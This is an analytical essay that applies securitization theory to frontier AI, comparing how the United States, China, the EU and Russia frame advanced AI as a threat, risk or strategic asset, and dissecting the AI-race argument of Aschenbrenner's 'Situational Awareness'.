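# How Great Powers Frame Advanced AI as a Security Threat, and What Follows

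## How a technology becomes a security issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Officials, executives and scientists have come to speak of these systems as a matter of survival, but they disagree about whose survival is at stake. Some fear that a rival state will develop them first, while others think the technology would be dangerous whoever owned it. Which view a government adopts matters because people who hold the first tend to want speed and secrecy, while people who hold the second tend to want limits that bind everyone.

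Such claims take hold through what political scientists call securitization, in which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, and that status justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version of the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their approach is called the Copenhagen School, after the city's peace research institute. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) traces it to a dispute in the 1990s. Security had until then mostly meant a state's ability to survive military attack, and a new generation of scholars wanted it to include poverty, human rights and the environment. The Copenhagen group objected that treating any issue as a security matter leads the state to handle it as an emergency. They kept survival as the meaning of security, but studied how people come to treat something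 as a threat rather than what threatens a country.

### From a claim to an emergency

The process begins with a speaker who has standing, in most cases a minister, a general or someone else whose word on danger carries weight. The speaker says that something with a rightful claim to survive will perish unless somebody acts. The theory's term for the endangered thing is the referent object. Usually it is a state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or an animal species. The speaker then asks for extraordinary measures, meaning actions that people would not accept in normal politics, such as secret programmes, emergency powers or a halt to a whole industry. Last comes an audience, which may accept or refuse. If it refuses, there has only been a securitizing move. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, on which a political community must come to share the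 understanding that something is "an existential threat to a valued referent object". (Existential here just means that survival is at stake.)

François Hollande's speech after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015 has all these parts, and E-IR's textbook chapter *Securitisation Theory* analyzes it in these terms. Hollande said France was at war with an army of jihadists. He called destroying the Islamic State group a necessity for the international community, which left little room for delay. He also announced border controls and a state of emergency. Over the following months, he increased French strikes in Syria, and the security forces gained controversial powers at home. E-IR counts this as a successful securitization.

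Wæver (1995), in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, compares saying "security" to making a promise. Saying "I promise" creates an obligation rather than describing one. Similarly, an official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to stop it by whatever means are necessary. The claim can fail, though, which leaves the speaker worse off. Wæver interprets the collapse of the East European regimes in 1989 as such a failure. For decades those regimes had met crises by calling for order, but in the last crisis nobody in the ruling elite wanted to make that call.

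### Ten deaths and five deaths

Suppose smoke from a coal plant just inside country A kills ten people a year across the border in country B, and one day A fires a missile into B and kills five. Most onlookers would think B's government had gone mad if it bombed the plant, but they would find bombing the missile site at least understandable, and some would find it justified. The smoke kills more people than the missile, so the number of deaths cannot explain the difference in how onlookers would react.

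Wæver distinguishes the missile from the smoke mostly by intention. Following Buzan, he notes that environmental harm is generally unintended, whereas the field of security grew up around contests of will, in which one state tries to override another's sovereignty. Unlike the missile, the smoke doesn't put B's independence in question, so B responds to it with complaints, negotiation and perhaps a claim for compensation.

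One missile is evidence that more may follow, and B's government would be foolish to ignore that, so it isn't arbitrary to treat a missile differently from a plant's smoke. But the physical facts alone don't determine what counts as a security issue. Suppose B's prime minister announces that A put the plant there on purpose, to empty the border region, and parliament believes it. The smoke and the ten deaths are the same as before, but the cabinet can now seriously discuss sabotage.

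Frontier AI doesn't fit this example neatly, which is a large part of why people argue about it. A rival army with better AI looks like the missile. An AI system that accidentally escapes its developers' control looks more like the plant, and people who warn of it are asking governments to treat an accident as seriously as they would normally treat only an attack.

### Who has to agree

The audience is the weakest part of the theory as first stated. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde made securitization depend on the audience's acceptance but wrote little about who the audience is or how an observer could tell that it had accepted. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) reviews attempts to fix this. One proposal treats a change in policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees and it is unclear how much change is enough. There is also often more than one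 audience. In 2003 Tony Blair did not win over the British public for the invasion of Iraq, but he won the vote in Parliament, which was what he needed to act. Balzacq and colleagues call a body with that power the enabling audience.

For AI, the enabling audience depends on the measure. A legislature can approve funding. An export ban needs the cooperation of allied governments and their firms to work abroad. A global halt would need the agreement of governments that regard each other as the threat.

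Many of the people who warn about AI are scientists with no power to order a response, and studies classify their role differently. The textbook chapter from E-IR puts academics, think tanks and the media among the "functional actors", who shape how people see a danger but lack the power to lift it above politics. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), which codes twenty-five American texts on the subject, treats the scientists as the securitizing actors and national governments as the functional actors whom the scientists try to engage. The choice of label makes little difference, but a scientist's warning becomes policy only when a government takes it up, and that government may have its own idea of what needs protecting.

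### Nations, blocs and humanity

In 1995 Wæver held that security, as a concept, refers to the state, and that talk of "global security" had no literature or tradition behind it. Buzan and Wæver (2009) returned to security above the level of the state in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*. Copenhagen theorists had concentrated on the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups easily cast each other as threats. They had thought audiences were hard to find at higher levels. Buzan and Wæver called securitization on this larger scale "macrosecuritization". Its referent object is a bloc, a civilization or humanity as a whole. When a macrosecuritization takes hold, governments come to treat many smaller worries as parts of a single central danger.

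With that in hand, it is possible to define the two ways of presenting AI that opened this section. The national framing presents AI as a contest in which a rival's lead threatens the nation. The humanity framing presents AI itself as a threat to all people, whoever builds it. (The literature calls them national securitization and humanity securitization, which is a little misleading, since a speaker can use either framing and persuade nobody.)

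The humanity framing is only one kind of macrosecuritization. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in 2024. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read it as a case for protecting the "free world" from rivals such as China. A bloc of countries is larger than a nation, so this looks like macrosecuritization under the 2009 definition, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the essay with the national texts. That seems right, because the free world excludes China. An appeal on behalf of a bloc gives its members a reason to cooperate with each other, but no reason to accept limits alongside the rival.

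No world government exists to accept an appeal on behalf of humanity, so its success depends on consensus among the great powers. The political scientist Nathan Sears blames rivalry among these powers for most past failures. Such an appeal also lacks the clear enemy that helps unite a nation or a bloc.

### What a speaker asks for

Talk of danger also comes in milder forms. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a scheme from the political scientist Mark Rhinard and colleagues that distinguishes three ways of talking about a problem. The quickest way to tell them apart is usually by what the speaker wants done.

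| | The danger as the speaker describes it | What the speaker asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat language | A direct and present danger to survival, usually with an enemy behind it | Exceptional action, such as secrecy or emergency powers |
| Risk language | Conditions that could lead to harm later | Precaution: safety margins, monitoring, regulation |
| Ordinary politics | A problem that people can measure and adjust | A trade-off against other goods |

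Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count risk language as a second, gentler kind of securitization. Under the 1998 definition, risk language isn't securitization, because the speaker asks for nothing outside the normal rules. This stricter definition is more helpful for AI, where it is often important to ask whether anyone has broken with normal politics or only sounded alarmed.

The size of the danger a text describes does not determine whether it uses the language of risk or of threat. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, have produced statements that describe catastrophic and existential risks to humanity. Because these statements call for technical research and prudent international governance, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify them as risk language. They classify the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement (2023) as threat language because it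 names human extinction and sets AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. This second classification is weaker, since the statement proposes no measures and the "global priority" it calls for could mean a research budget just as well as a worldwide ban.

Describing a technology as a threat makes it easier for a government to bypass regular decision-making and expand its powers. Describing it as a risk can leave people feeling that insecurity is permanent, so that constant monitoring begins to look normal.

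### Strategic asset and existential threat

Much official talk about AI is about power, not directly about survival. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) distinguishes AI as a commercial product from AI as a state's strategic asset, used to project power and for military and intelligence work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems at or above human level across many fields.) Officials who call AI a strategic asset are saying that a country is better off having it, as countries have said of oil and shipyards. They usually go on to ask for money, talent and protection from foreign buyers.

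Calling AI an existential threat means that something may not survive it. This claim is easy to confuse with the claim that AI is a valuable asset, because the national framing includes both. In that framing, AI is worth owning, and it is so valuable that a rival's possession of it becomes the threat. In the humanity framing, the threat is AI itself, and owning it first doesn't help.

A minister might say in a speech that AI will decide which country leads the century, and two paragraphs later that it could end civilization if it escapes human control. The first claim supports a faster programme and the second a slower one, so the audience can accept whichever it likes. Analysts therefore have to identify what the speaker thinks would cause the catastrophe, because the word "existential" alone doesn't show this.

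### A subsidy, an export ban and a treaty

Policies are harder to classify than speeches. A subsidy for domestic chip factories, for example, goes through the same budget and bargaining as the subsidies parliaments grant every year to farms, railways and film studios. A minister may defend it in the gravest terms, but if the only result is a vote on an appropriation, the subsidy is evidence that the country regards AI as an asset and little evidence of securitization. It would be stronger evidence of securitization if the government spent the money in secret or took over the factories by decree.

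An export ban is closer to the line between ordinary policy and securitization. It stops otherwise lawful sales, normally on the stated ground of the buyer's nationality, so it involves a rival from the start. Max describes such controls as strategic logic imposed from above on commercial fields. But states have long had export-control laws, with licences and published lists, and a ban under those laws may be an ordinary administrative act. The case for calling it securitization would be stronger if the ban broke with earlier practice and lawmakers or allies accepted the break because they were convinced of the threat. Such acceptance is not automatic. American officials have presented European reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, but Max thinks the outcome is open because European firms have commercial interests and good experiences of their own to weigh against the warning.

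The significance of a treaty depends on its contents. An agreement to exchange reports of AI accidents would be routine diplomacy. An agreement to stop training systems above a certain size, with foreign inspectors in each country's data centres, would require states to give up freedoms they normally guard closely. They seem unlikely to sign it unless they first accept that the danger takes priority over their rivalry. Even then, signing wouldn't prove that they had adopted the humanity framing. States gave up their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons, according to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, and only afterwards negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention.

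The same paper distinguishes regulation that requires securitization from regulation that doesn't. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have comparable duties, so the government doesn't need an emergency to justify such a requirement. But the paper argues that AI would probably have to be securitized before the government could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability.

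Some scholars doubt that the line between normal and exceptional politics is firm enough to rely on. Balzacq and colleagues note that several approaches to securitization do without it and look instead for distinctive policies, whether or not they are exceptional. The doubt is reasonable, because emergency powers can become routine. The distinction is still useful for comparing a government's actions with what it did before, as in the three cases above.

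### Whether the danger is real

Many people new to this theory object that dangers exist whether or not anyone talks about them. A missile kills even if no one has called it a security issue, and if an AI system can help someone build a biological weapon, it can do so in a country where no minister has mentioned the risk.

Securitization theorists can accept that a threat is real and still study how it came to be treated as a security issue, though some accounts of the theory obscure this. The E-IR chapter says that issues become security problems through the act of referring to them as such, which can sound like a claim that the problems are imaginary. But the same chapter says that securitization theorists do not dispute the existence of the Islamic State group or its attacks in Europe. They study how the attacks came to count as war. Critical Legal Thinking compares terrorism, which has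 led to emergency politics, with road accidents, which kill many more people each year but have never justified suspending civil rights.

Securitization theory explains which dangers get priority, but not whether they exist or how large they are. An analyst can therefore conclude that a government has securitized AI without taking a view on whether the systems are dangerous. Nor does finding that a warning went unheeded require the analyst to conclude that it was mistaken.

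Scholars also disagree about whether securitization is a good thing, and the theory is not neutral on this question. Wæver wants issues moved back into ordinary politics, where people can argue and compromise. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells lean the same way on AI and prefer risk management to threat language. Critics of the Copenhagen School answer that some problems, such as climate change, are bad enough to deserve emergency treatment, and that governments will not find the resources without it. For AI, that argument depends on how severe the danger is and how much time there is to deal with it, which in turn depend on the systems and the people who build them.

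## How the United States, China and other powers describe advanced AI

Governments disagree about what kind of danger AI poses, and officials within the same government often do too. Researchers have measured this most closely in the United States, where a national security commission and the White House described AI in very different terms within four years of each other.

### Counting words in Washington

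Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells took their twenty-five texts from three kinds of American source: government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They tagged passages with codes, or labels, such as "threat", "regulation" and "militarization". They drew an initial list of codes from securitization theory and expanded it to thirty after a round of reading. They then used software to count how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together. "Security" was the most common with 1,367 occurrences, followed by "risk" with 1,135, while "threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255.

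The clearest contrast is between two official documents, one from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and the other President Biden's 2023 executive order. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who cite the commission's interim report of November 2019, count 696 references to China in the commission's text. "Militarization" accounts for 10.67% of the codings in that text and "regulation" for 3.34%. In the executive order, "militarization" accounts for 1.60%, "regulation" for 20.32% and "risk" for 42.24%.

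The two researchers explain the gap mainly by the institutions' different purposes. Defence and security bodies are responsible for looking for adversaries, whereas a president's order to civilian departments has to tell them what to regulate. The researchers also consider a party-political explanation, since most of the threat-oriented texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-oriented ones from Biden's. They leave this open because Trump's own orders fit both categories. His 2019 order has a section on protecting the American advantage in AI, but his 2020 order on AI in federal agencies mostly treats security as a matter of indirect consequences.

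Evidence from outside their corpus favours the institutional explanation. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications, along with policy documents from government agencies, commissions and think tanks. It cites a 2023 Defense Department strategy that aims at "decisive superiority on the battlefield for years to come". Biden's order dates from the same year, so a single administration used both kinds of language at once, depending on which department was writing.

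Twenty-five texts is a very small sample to divide among government, science and the press, and replacing one long report could shift the results. The paper gives no figure for agreement between coders. The researchers also looked for government documents that explicitly connected AI with national security, technological risk or emerging threats, which would exclude a paper on AI and farm productivity. Their corpus can therefore show which kinds of security talk exist, but not how much of Washington's talk about AI concerns security.

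The percentages depend on subject matter as well as tone. In a 2020 background paper on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which informs members of Congress, "militarization" makes up 43.7% of the codings, four times the commission's share. The research service was probably not four times as alarmed. A paper about what armies do with AI will receive that code often, however calm its author is, just as an order that tells agencies to write rules will score high on "regulation". The figures are good evidence that the American government had no single description of AI, but weaker evidence of how threatened anyone felt.

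### From risk to race

The corpus stops in 2024, before Trump returned to office in January 2025. He soon issued a new order on AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the order's stated concern for "American technological leadership" and describes how the new administration treated safeguards as a threat to that lead. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". In the same speech, he accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armies, spy on people and spread propaganda abroad.

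The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It presents AI as a contest for global dominance, to be won through faster innovation, more data centres and power plants at home, and exports of American technology to allies. It also provides for government tests of the most capable systems for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, an approach similar to that of Biden's order.

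Vance's speech fits securitization theory awkwardly. It has a hostile other, as threat language should, but speakers who name an enemy normally ask for more state power, and Vance wanted governments to do less. Abiri calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI laws by individual states, and its supporters warned that without it the country would lose the race to China. The ban never became law. Even if it had, the vote would have been weak evidence that lawmakers had accepted an emergency, because federal limits on state laws are a familiar kind of American legislation.

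In September 2026 the debate shifted from regulation to whether companies should slow down at all. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace, and the heads of several competitors agreed. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that Trump, in Ireland the next day, attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He said there could be guardrails but didn't specify any, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

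He became blunter over the next two weeks. On 14 September he phoned in to a conference where Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia was speaking. He called the alarm "a hoax" and said the robots would not be taking over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he promised the General Assembly on 22 September that he would encourage the technology. On 26 September he compared the fears to those about global warming and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Al Jazeera's report from that day, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), also quotes his reason for not working with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." On 29 September he predicted that there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second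 place, according to Mint's *Trump's AI game plan*.

It is hard to find an existential threat in this, because Trump doesn't say what would happen to the loser and speaks of the rival quite warmly. On the same September day in Ireland, he said that China had been "very fair with us" in recent years and that he and Xi Jinping were "going to get along", according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). The researchers He and Heeks distinguish talk of an "AI race" or "AI competition" from talk of an "AI arms race" or "AI cold war", and think that only the latter presents the other country as a threat that calls for exceptional measures. By that standard, Trump mostly describes AI as a prize. He came closer to threat language in December, when he called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world, according to the Russian outlet Life.ru's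 *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports a more specific concern among other American officials and lawmakers, that China could use powerful AI to improve its surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions. It also cites an estimate by David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, that the American lead was only six to nine months. That is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that the country is ahead "by a lot". A lead of a few months is a reason to hurry. Trump cites a long lead as a reason not to slow down, although it would, if anything, make slowing down less risky.

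Trump acknowledges some dangers. Speaking to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that required great care. In his next sentence, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), he opposed any form of "globalist regulation". He mentioned risks without making the usual request for precautions. Some members of Congress had by then joined the calls for a slower pace, so he doesn't speak for the whole government. Remarks to reporters and at summits are also a different kind of source from a commission's report, and it would be a mistake to treat them and the 2019 percentages as one series.

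### Whom Beijing has to persuade

Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter in order to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Mobilization matters because Beijing mostly sets goals and depends on provinces, cities and firms to spend the money and build things. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the years from 2017 to early 2020 as a "Go-Go Era", when central and local initiatives drove the growth of Chinese AI under very little regulation. China's share of the world's equity investment in AI reached 48% in 2017, the year the central government published its national AI plan.

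Zeng argues that security talk was persuasive because China has long been anxious about technological weakness and the Communist Party worries about the security of its own rule. Tension with the United States has sharpened both concerns. In Zeng's account, the main audience is domestic. A Chinese leader who warns about falling behind wants a provincial party secretary to put AI ahead of other projects, whereas an American official who warns about China wants votes in Congress or cooperation from allies.

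It is difficult to tell whether that audience has been convinced, because a mayor who opens an AI industrial park after such a speech may believe in the threat or may want the investment and a promotion. Zeng also warns that although talk of security helps win domestic actors' support, it could make the country more inward-looking and techno-nationalist, which would harm the AI industry the talk was meant to promote.

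The mobilization has since intensified. In 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology held a session on AI that its minister, Li Lecheng, presented as a response to Xi's "important instructions". Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s New National System* explains that Xi wanted AI development to make full use of the "new national system", in which ministries, industries and nominally private firms work towards a goal set by the Party. The stated aim was self-reliance, and the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, had already tied AI to national security. Bartley sees such developments as a challenge to the theory of "fragmented authoritarianism", which holds that Chinese policy emerges from bargaining among ministries and localities. On this view, Beijing now has a firmer grip, and local governments and firms are under pressure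 to align with national security goals.

Directing private firms towards a national goal on the party leader's instructions would be a striking break with normal politics in a parliamentary democracy. It may not be extraordinary in China, where the Party has run campaigns like this for decades in fields that have little to do with security. An analyst who uses the same checklist in both countries could therefore end up calling ordinary Chinese government an emergency. It is better to compare China's current approach with its own earlier practice, which has changed considerably since the loosely regulated years after 2017.

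The Party also worries about what AI systems tell people. The release of the American chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 made many in China anxious about losing ground to the United States. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) finds that it also raised concerns about ideological and regime security. China responded with rules for generative AI, which produces text and images, to preserve stability at home. A chatbot that contradicts the Party's account of its history would raise these concerns even if China had built it and led the world in AI. The referent object here is therefore the Party's rule. This doesn't quite fit the national framing, in which the threat is a rival's lead, or the humanity framing, in which it is a danger to all people.

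China's military thinkers sound less confident than American descriptions of them suggest. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) describes considerable admiration for American leadership in AI and a focus on catching up, with little about overtaking.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. English-speaking specialists usually say "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attackers, a distinction close to the one between the power plant's smoke and the missile in the previous section. *Anquan* appears in the standard terms for workplace safety and national security, and it is the usual translation of "safety" in "AI safety". An official who calls for AI *anquan* may therefore want models that don't malfunction, systems that hackers can't break into, chatbots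 that don't undermine the Party, or all of these.

Chinese uses one broad word for safety and security, but speakers can distinguish the two by adding a word or two when they need to. German *Sicherheit* and Russian *bezopasnost* are just as broad, and few people would conclude that German engineers can't tell accidents from attacks. The broad word matters mostly because it allows a policy to start with one meaning and expand into another without anyone announcing the change. For example, a ministry can introduce a testing requirement to catch faulty models and also use it to check the models' political output.

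Officials routinely pair *anquan* with development, following the Party's standard formula of attending to development and security together. Either can be a reason for the other. A country that fails to develop AI becomes insecure because rivals overtake it, while uncontrolled development threatens stability. The Substack newsletter csloh calls merging the two an age-old Party mantra that increasingly appears on local agendas, and cites Han Wenxiu, a senior economic official, repeating it. The newsletter also reports that Fu Xiaoqiang, of a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, proposed closer coordination between the Party's commissions on science and on national security.

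This formula makes Chinese statements hard to sort into the two framings. A Chinese official is expected to make the case for speed and the case for caution in the same paragraph, whereas in Washington the two cases tend to come from different people, who then attack each other. The pairing also appears in the name of China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the association mainly represents China in discussions abroad and has little role in testing systems at home.

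Chinese scholars are also studying how AI relates to national security. An October 2025 article on the Marxism Research Network, which is connected with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, rejects treating AI itself as a new type of security threat, an approach it calls "risk-originalism", as too narrow. It proposes a "holistic security view" that also considers how AI can strengthen the state's own security work and how it redistributes power among countries. The article isn't government policy, but it suggests that scholars in a state academy can describe AI as at least as much a tool for security as a danger to it.

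Xi speaks differently to foreign audiences. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and called for a "symphony of international cooperation". He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. In these remarks, Xi presented AI as a development good that one rich country might keep to itself, and he did not call for emergency action. This framing is likely to appeal to governments that can't afford to build their own systems.

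Chinese officials also accuse Washington of turning technology into a security issue. They have described talk of a new cold war as an "attack and smear" campaign by some political forces in the United States, and they routinely attribute American restrictions on technology sales to a "cold war mentality", as He and Heeks show. The complaint has some basis, but Beijing's own use of security language to mobilize people at home makes it less convincing.

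Chinese officials also talk about severe risks from AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gathers statements by Chinese officials and experts to argue that Beijing might accept limits on AI. MIRI campaigns to stop the development of superhuman AI, so it has reason to look for such signs. The collection is good evidence against the idea that Chinese leaders see AI only as a race. It can't show how much weight those statements carry inside the government, because anyone choosing quotations to argue that Beijing might accept limits will leave out the speeches about self-reliance.

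### Europe and Russia

The European Union's main AI law is the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI largely as a product. Systems that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights count as high-risk, and their makers must show that the systems meet the act's requirements before selling them. The act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU's treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state. EU institutions therefore have few occasions to describe AI as a matter of national survival.

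The act does recognize larger dangers. Its section on general-purpose models covers "systemic risks", and the preamble mentions that models could help with chemical and biological weapons and be hard to keep under human control. This is about as close as any major law comes to the concerns of the humanity framing. But the act requires evaluation, reporting and cybersecurity, measures that belong to the language of risk. More recently, the Commission has begun to talk about the race. Its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025, which Abiri cites, commits the Union to becoming "a global leader" in AI and stresses competitiveness.

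Russia has less AI than the United States or China, and has said less about it that is original. Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and Trump made a shorter version of the claim nine years later. The national strategy Putin approved by decree in 2019 is more sober. It lists prosperity, national security and public order, and a competitive economy as the aims of AI development. In 2023 Putin warned against a Western monopoly in AI and complained that foreign models were biased against Russian culture. His complaint is similar to the Chinese worry about chatbots, except that he saw a threat to national culture rather than to Party ideology.

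### Different objects or different rulebooks

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that the EU, the United States and China share a vocabulary of safety and risk but use it to govern different things. In their account, the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States treats it as a system that engineers can make more reliable, and China treats it as a part of society's infrastructure that the state has to keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that no common standard exists for translating one government's results into another's. If they are right, an agreement on AI safety could fail even among governments that wanted it.

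They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and built a network of terms for each jurisdiction. The software moves a window of fifteen terms through the texts and records which terms fall inside it together. For each pair it then calculates a score called normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means that two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means that neither appears without the other. Of the 135 windows that contain the Chinese word for "stability", 128 also contain *anquan*, but the score is only 0.242 because *anquan* is so common in these texts that many of those overlaps would be expected by chance.

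Guo and Zhang also measure how central each term is. A term's degree centrality is the share of the other terms it is linked to. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links to well-connected terms, and they use it to find the tools through which a government acts.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | high-risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan* (0.286) |
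| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generated or synthetic content (0.484) |
| Closest to "safety" or *anquan*, by NPMI | health (0.517), security (0.319) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |
| Degree centrality of "safety" or *anquan* | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Occurrences of "safety" or *anquan* | 154 | 26 | 196 |

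The results in the Chinese column match what Zeng found using other methods. Terms for content and content labelling have the highest eigenvector scores, as one would expect from regulators who worry about the information people get from AI systems. The link between *anquan* and stability is also consistent with this concern.

Guo and Zhang go further and call *anquan* a "super-node", the only term that connects technical matters directly with political ones. Their appendix gives little support for this. *Anquan* has the most links in the Chinese network, but "safety" has exactly the same degree centrality in the other two networks. (The degree values are all multiples of 1/49, so each network seems to have fifty terms, with the word linked to fourteen others.) A term that connects the parts of a network should also have high betweenness, which measures how often the shortest route between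 two other terms runs through it. *Anquan* scores 0.051, close to the 0.050 for "safety" in the American network and far below "research and development" at 0.298 and "algorithm" at 0.286.

The finding that Americans understand safety as engineering reliability is weaker still. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the American texts. "Robustness" and "reliability", the two words most closely associated with it, each appear in fifteen windows. As the software moves through a text, a single occurrence of a word falls into fifteen successive windows, so each of these words seems to occur only once. That is too little evidence for a conclusion about a country's idea of safety. The European link between safety and health has much more evidence, with 83 occurrences of "health", though part of it may reflect the stock phrase "health and safety".

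The American texts are also out of date. Privacy, bias and discrimination rank high in them, and one is Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. It would be difficult to infer Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" or the commission's 696 references to China from this network. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found a large gap between two documents from the same government, but Guo and Zhang pool each jurisdiction's texts, so they can't tell whether the gaps between countries are any larger than the gaps within them.

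Even perfect data of this kind would leave the main claim unproven. Suppose one country regulates cars mainly through crash tests and another mainly through exhaust limits. The word "safety" would appear alongside different terms in the two sets of rules, but both countries would still be regulating cars, and they could still negotiate about brakes. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do, but they conclude that rivalry over a single asset can't be what divides the three, since there is no single asset. That doesn't follow, because the United States and China can compete for the same chips and engineers however their regulators define AI.

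Governments that want different things could plausibly sign the same declaration in favour of "AI safety", because Chinese regulators often include political stability when they write about *anquan*, while European regulators have health and rights in mind when they write about safety. Negotiators can reduce this problem by naming the specific hazard, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

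## The argument that a rival must not get there first

Politicians who talk about an AI race rarely explain why losing it would be a catastrophe. The fullest explanation is the essay "Situational Awareness", in which Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence before China does. (Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task.) Written out as an argument, the national framing has four premises:

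1. The first state to build very advanced AI gains a decisive and lasting advantage.
2. The rival is trying to build it and will not stop.
3. The rival's lead would threaten the nation's survival.
4. Going faster lowers the total danger.

If all four claims are true, they justify extraordinary measures to win, but the case fails if any one of them is false. If followers catch up within months, for instance, coming first isn't worth such measures, and if speed adds more danger than it removes, a country should slow down however hostile its rival is. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, which breaks the argument up in a similar way, argues that people usually debate whether there is a race and wrongly leave the other claims as unstated assumptions.

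### The case for an American project

Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Aalborg University, which sets the essay as course reading, says that OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and that he later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion. Kannegieter (2024) reports that he expects AGI as soon as 2027 and thinks "the free world's very survival" is at stake.

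In his account, AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows about a year later. The country that owns it pulls ahead in every field of science and technology, including weapons, and can overcome even a nuclear deterrent. He thinks China can compete, partly by theft, because American labs are handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He worries most that China will steal a model that can do AI research just as progress is about to take off. He fears the Party could use superintelligence to make dictatorship permanent. He proposes a government-led effort, which he calls the Project, with security strong enough to keep out foreign intelligence services and enough new power plants to raise American electricity production by tens of percent.

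Aschenbrenner also takes seriously the danger that people will lose control of such systems. He calls controlling them an unsolved but solvable problem, and cites the danger as one of his reasons for racing. He argues that a country one or two months ahead has no time to be careful, whereas a country one to two years ahead could spend an extra six months on safety research at the critical point and still finish first.

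Gideon Futerman, a researcher at Oxford, replied in 2024 that the essay would make the dangerous world it described more likely. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", three described the race with China and only one clearly referred to the risk that AI itself poses to humanity. He read the essay as presenting China, rather than the technology, as the enemy.

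The word counts are weak evidence, since anyone writing for American officials will use "national security" often. Futerman's better objection is that the reasoning is circular. Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a few words, which leaves the Project as the only option, and then cites the need to beat China as the reason nobody can pause. Futerman adds that if AGI is as expensive as the essay predicts, it may be out of reach unless a government treats it as an emergency. In that case, the Project itself would create the deadline it was meant to meet.

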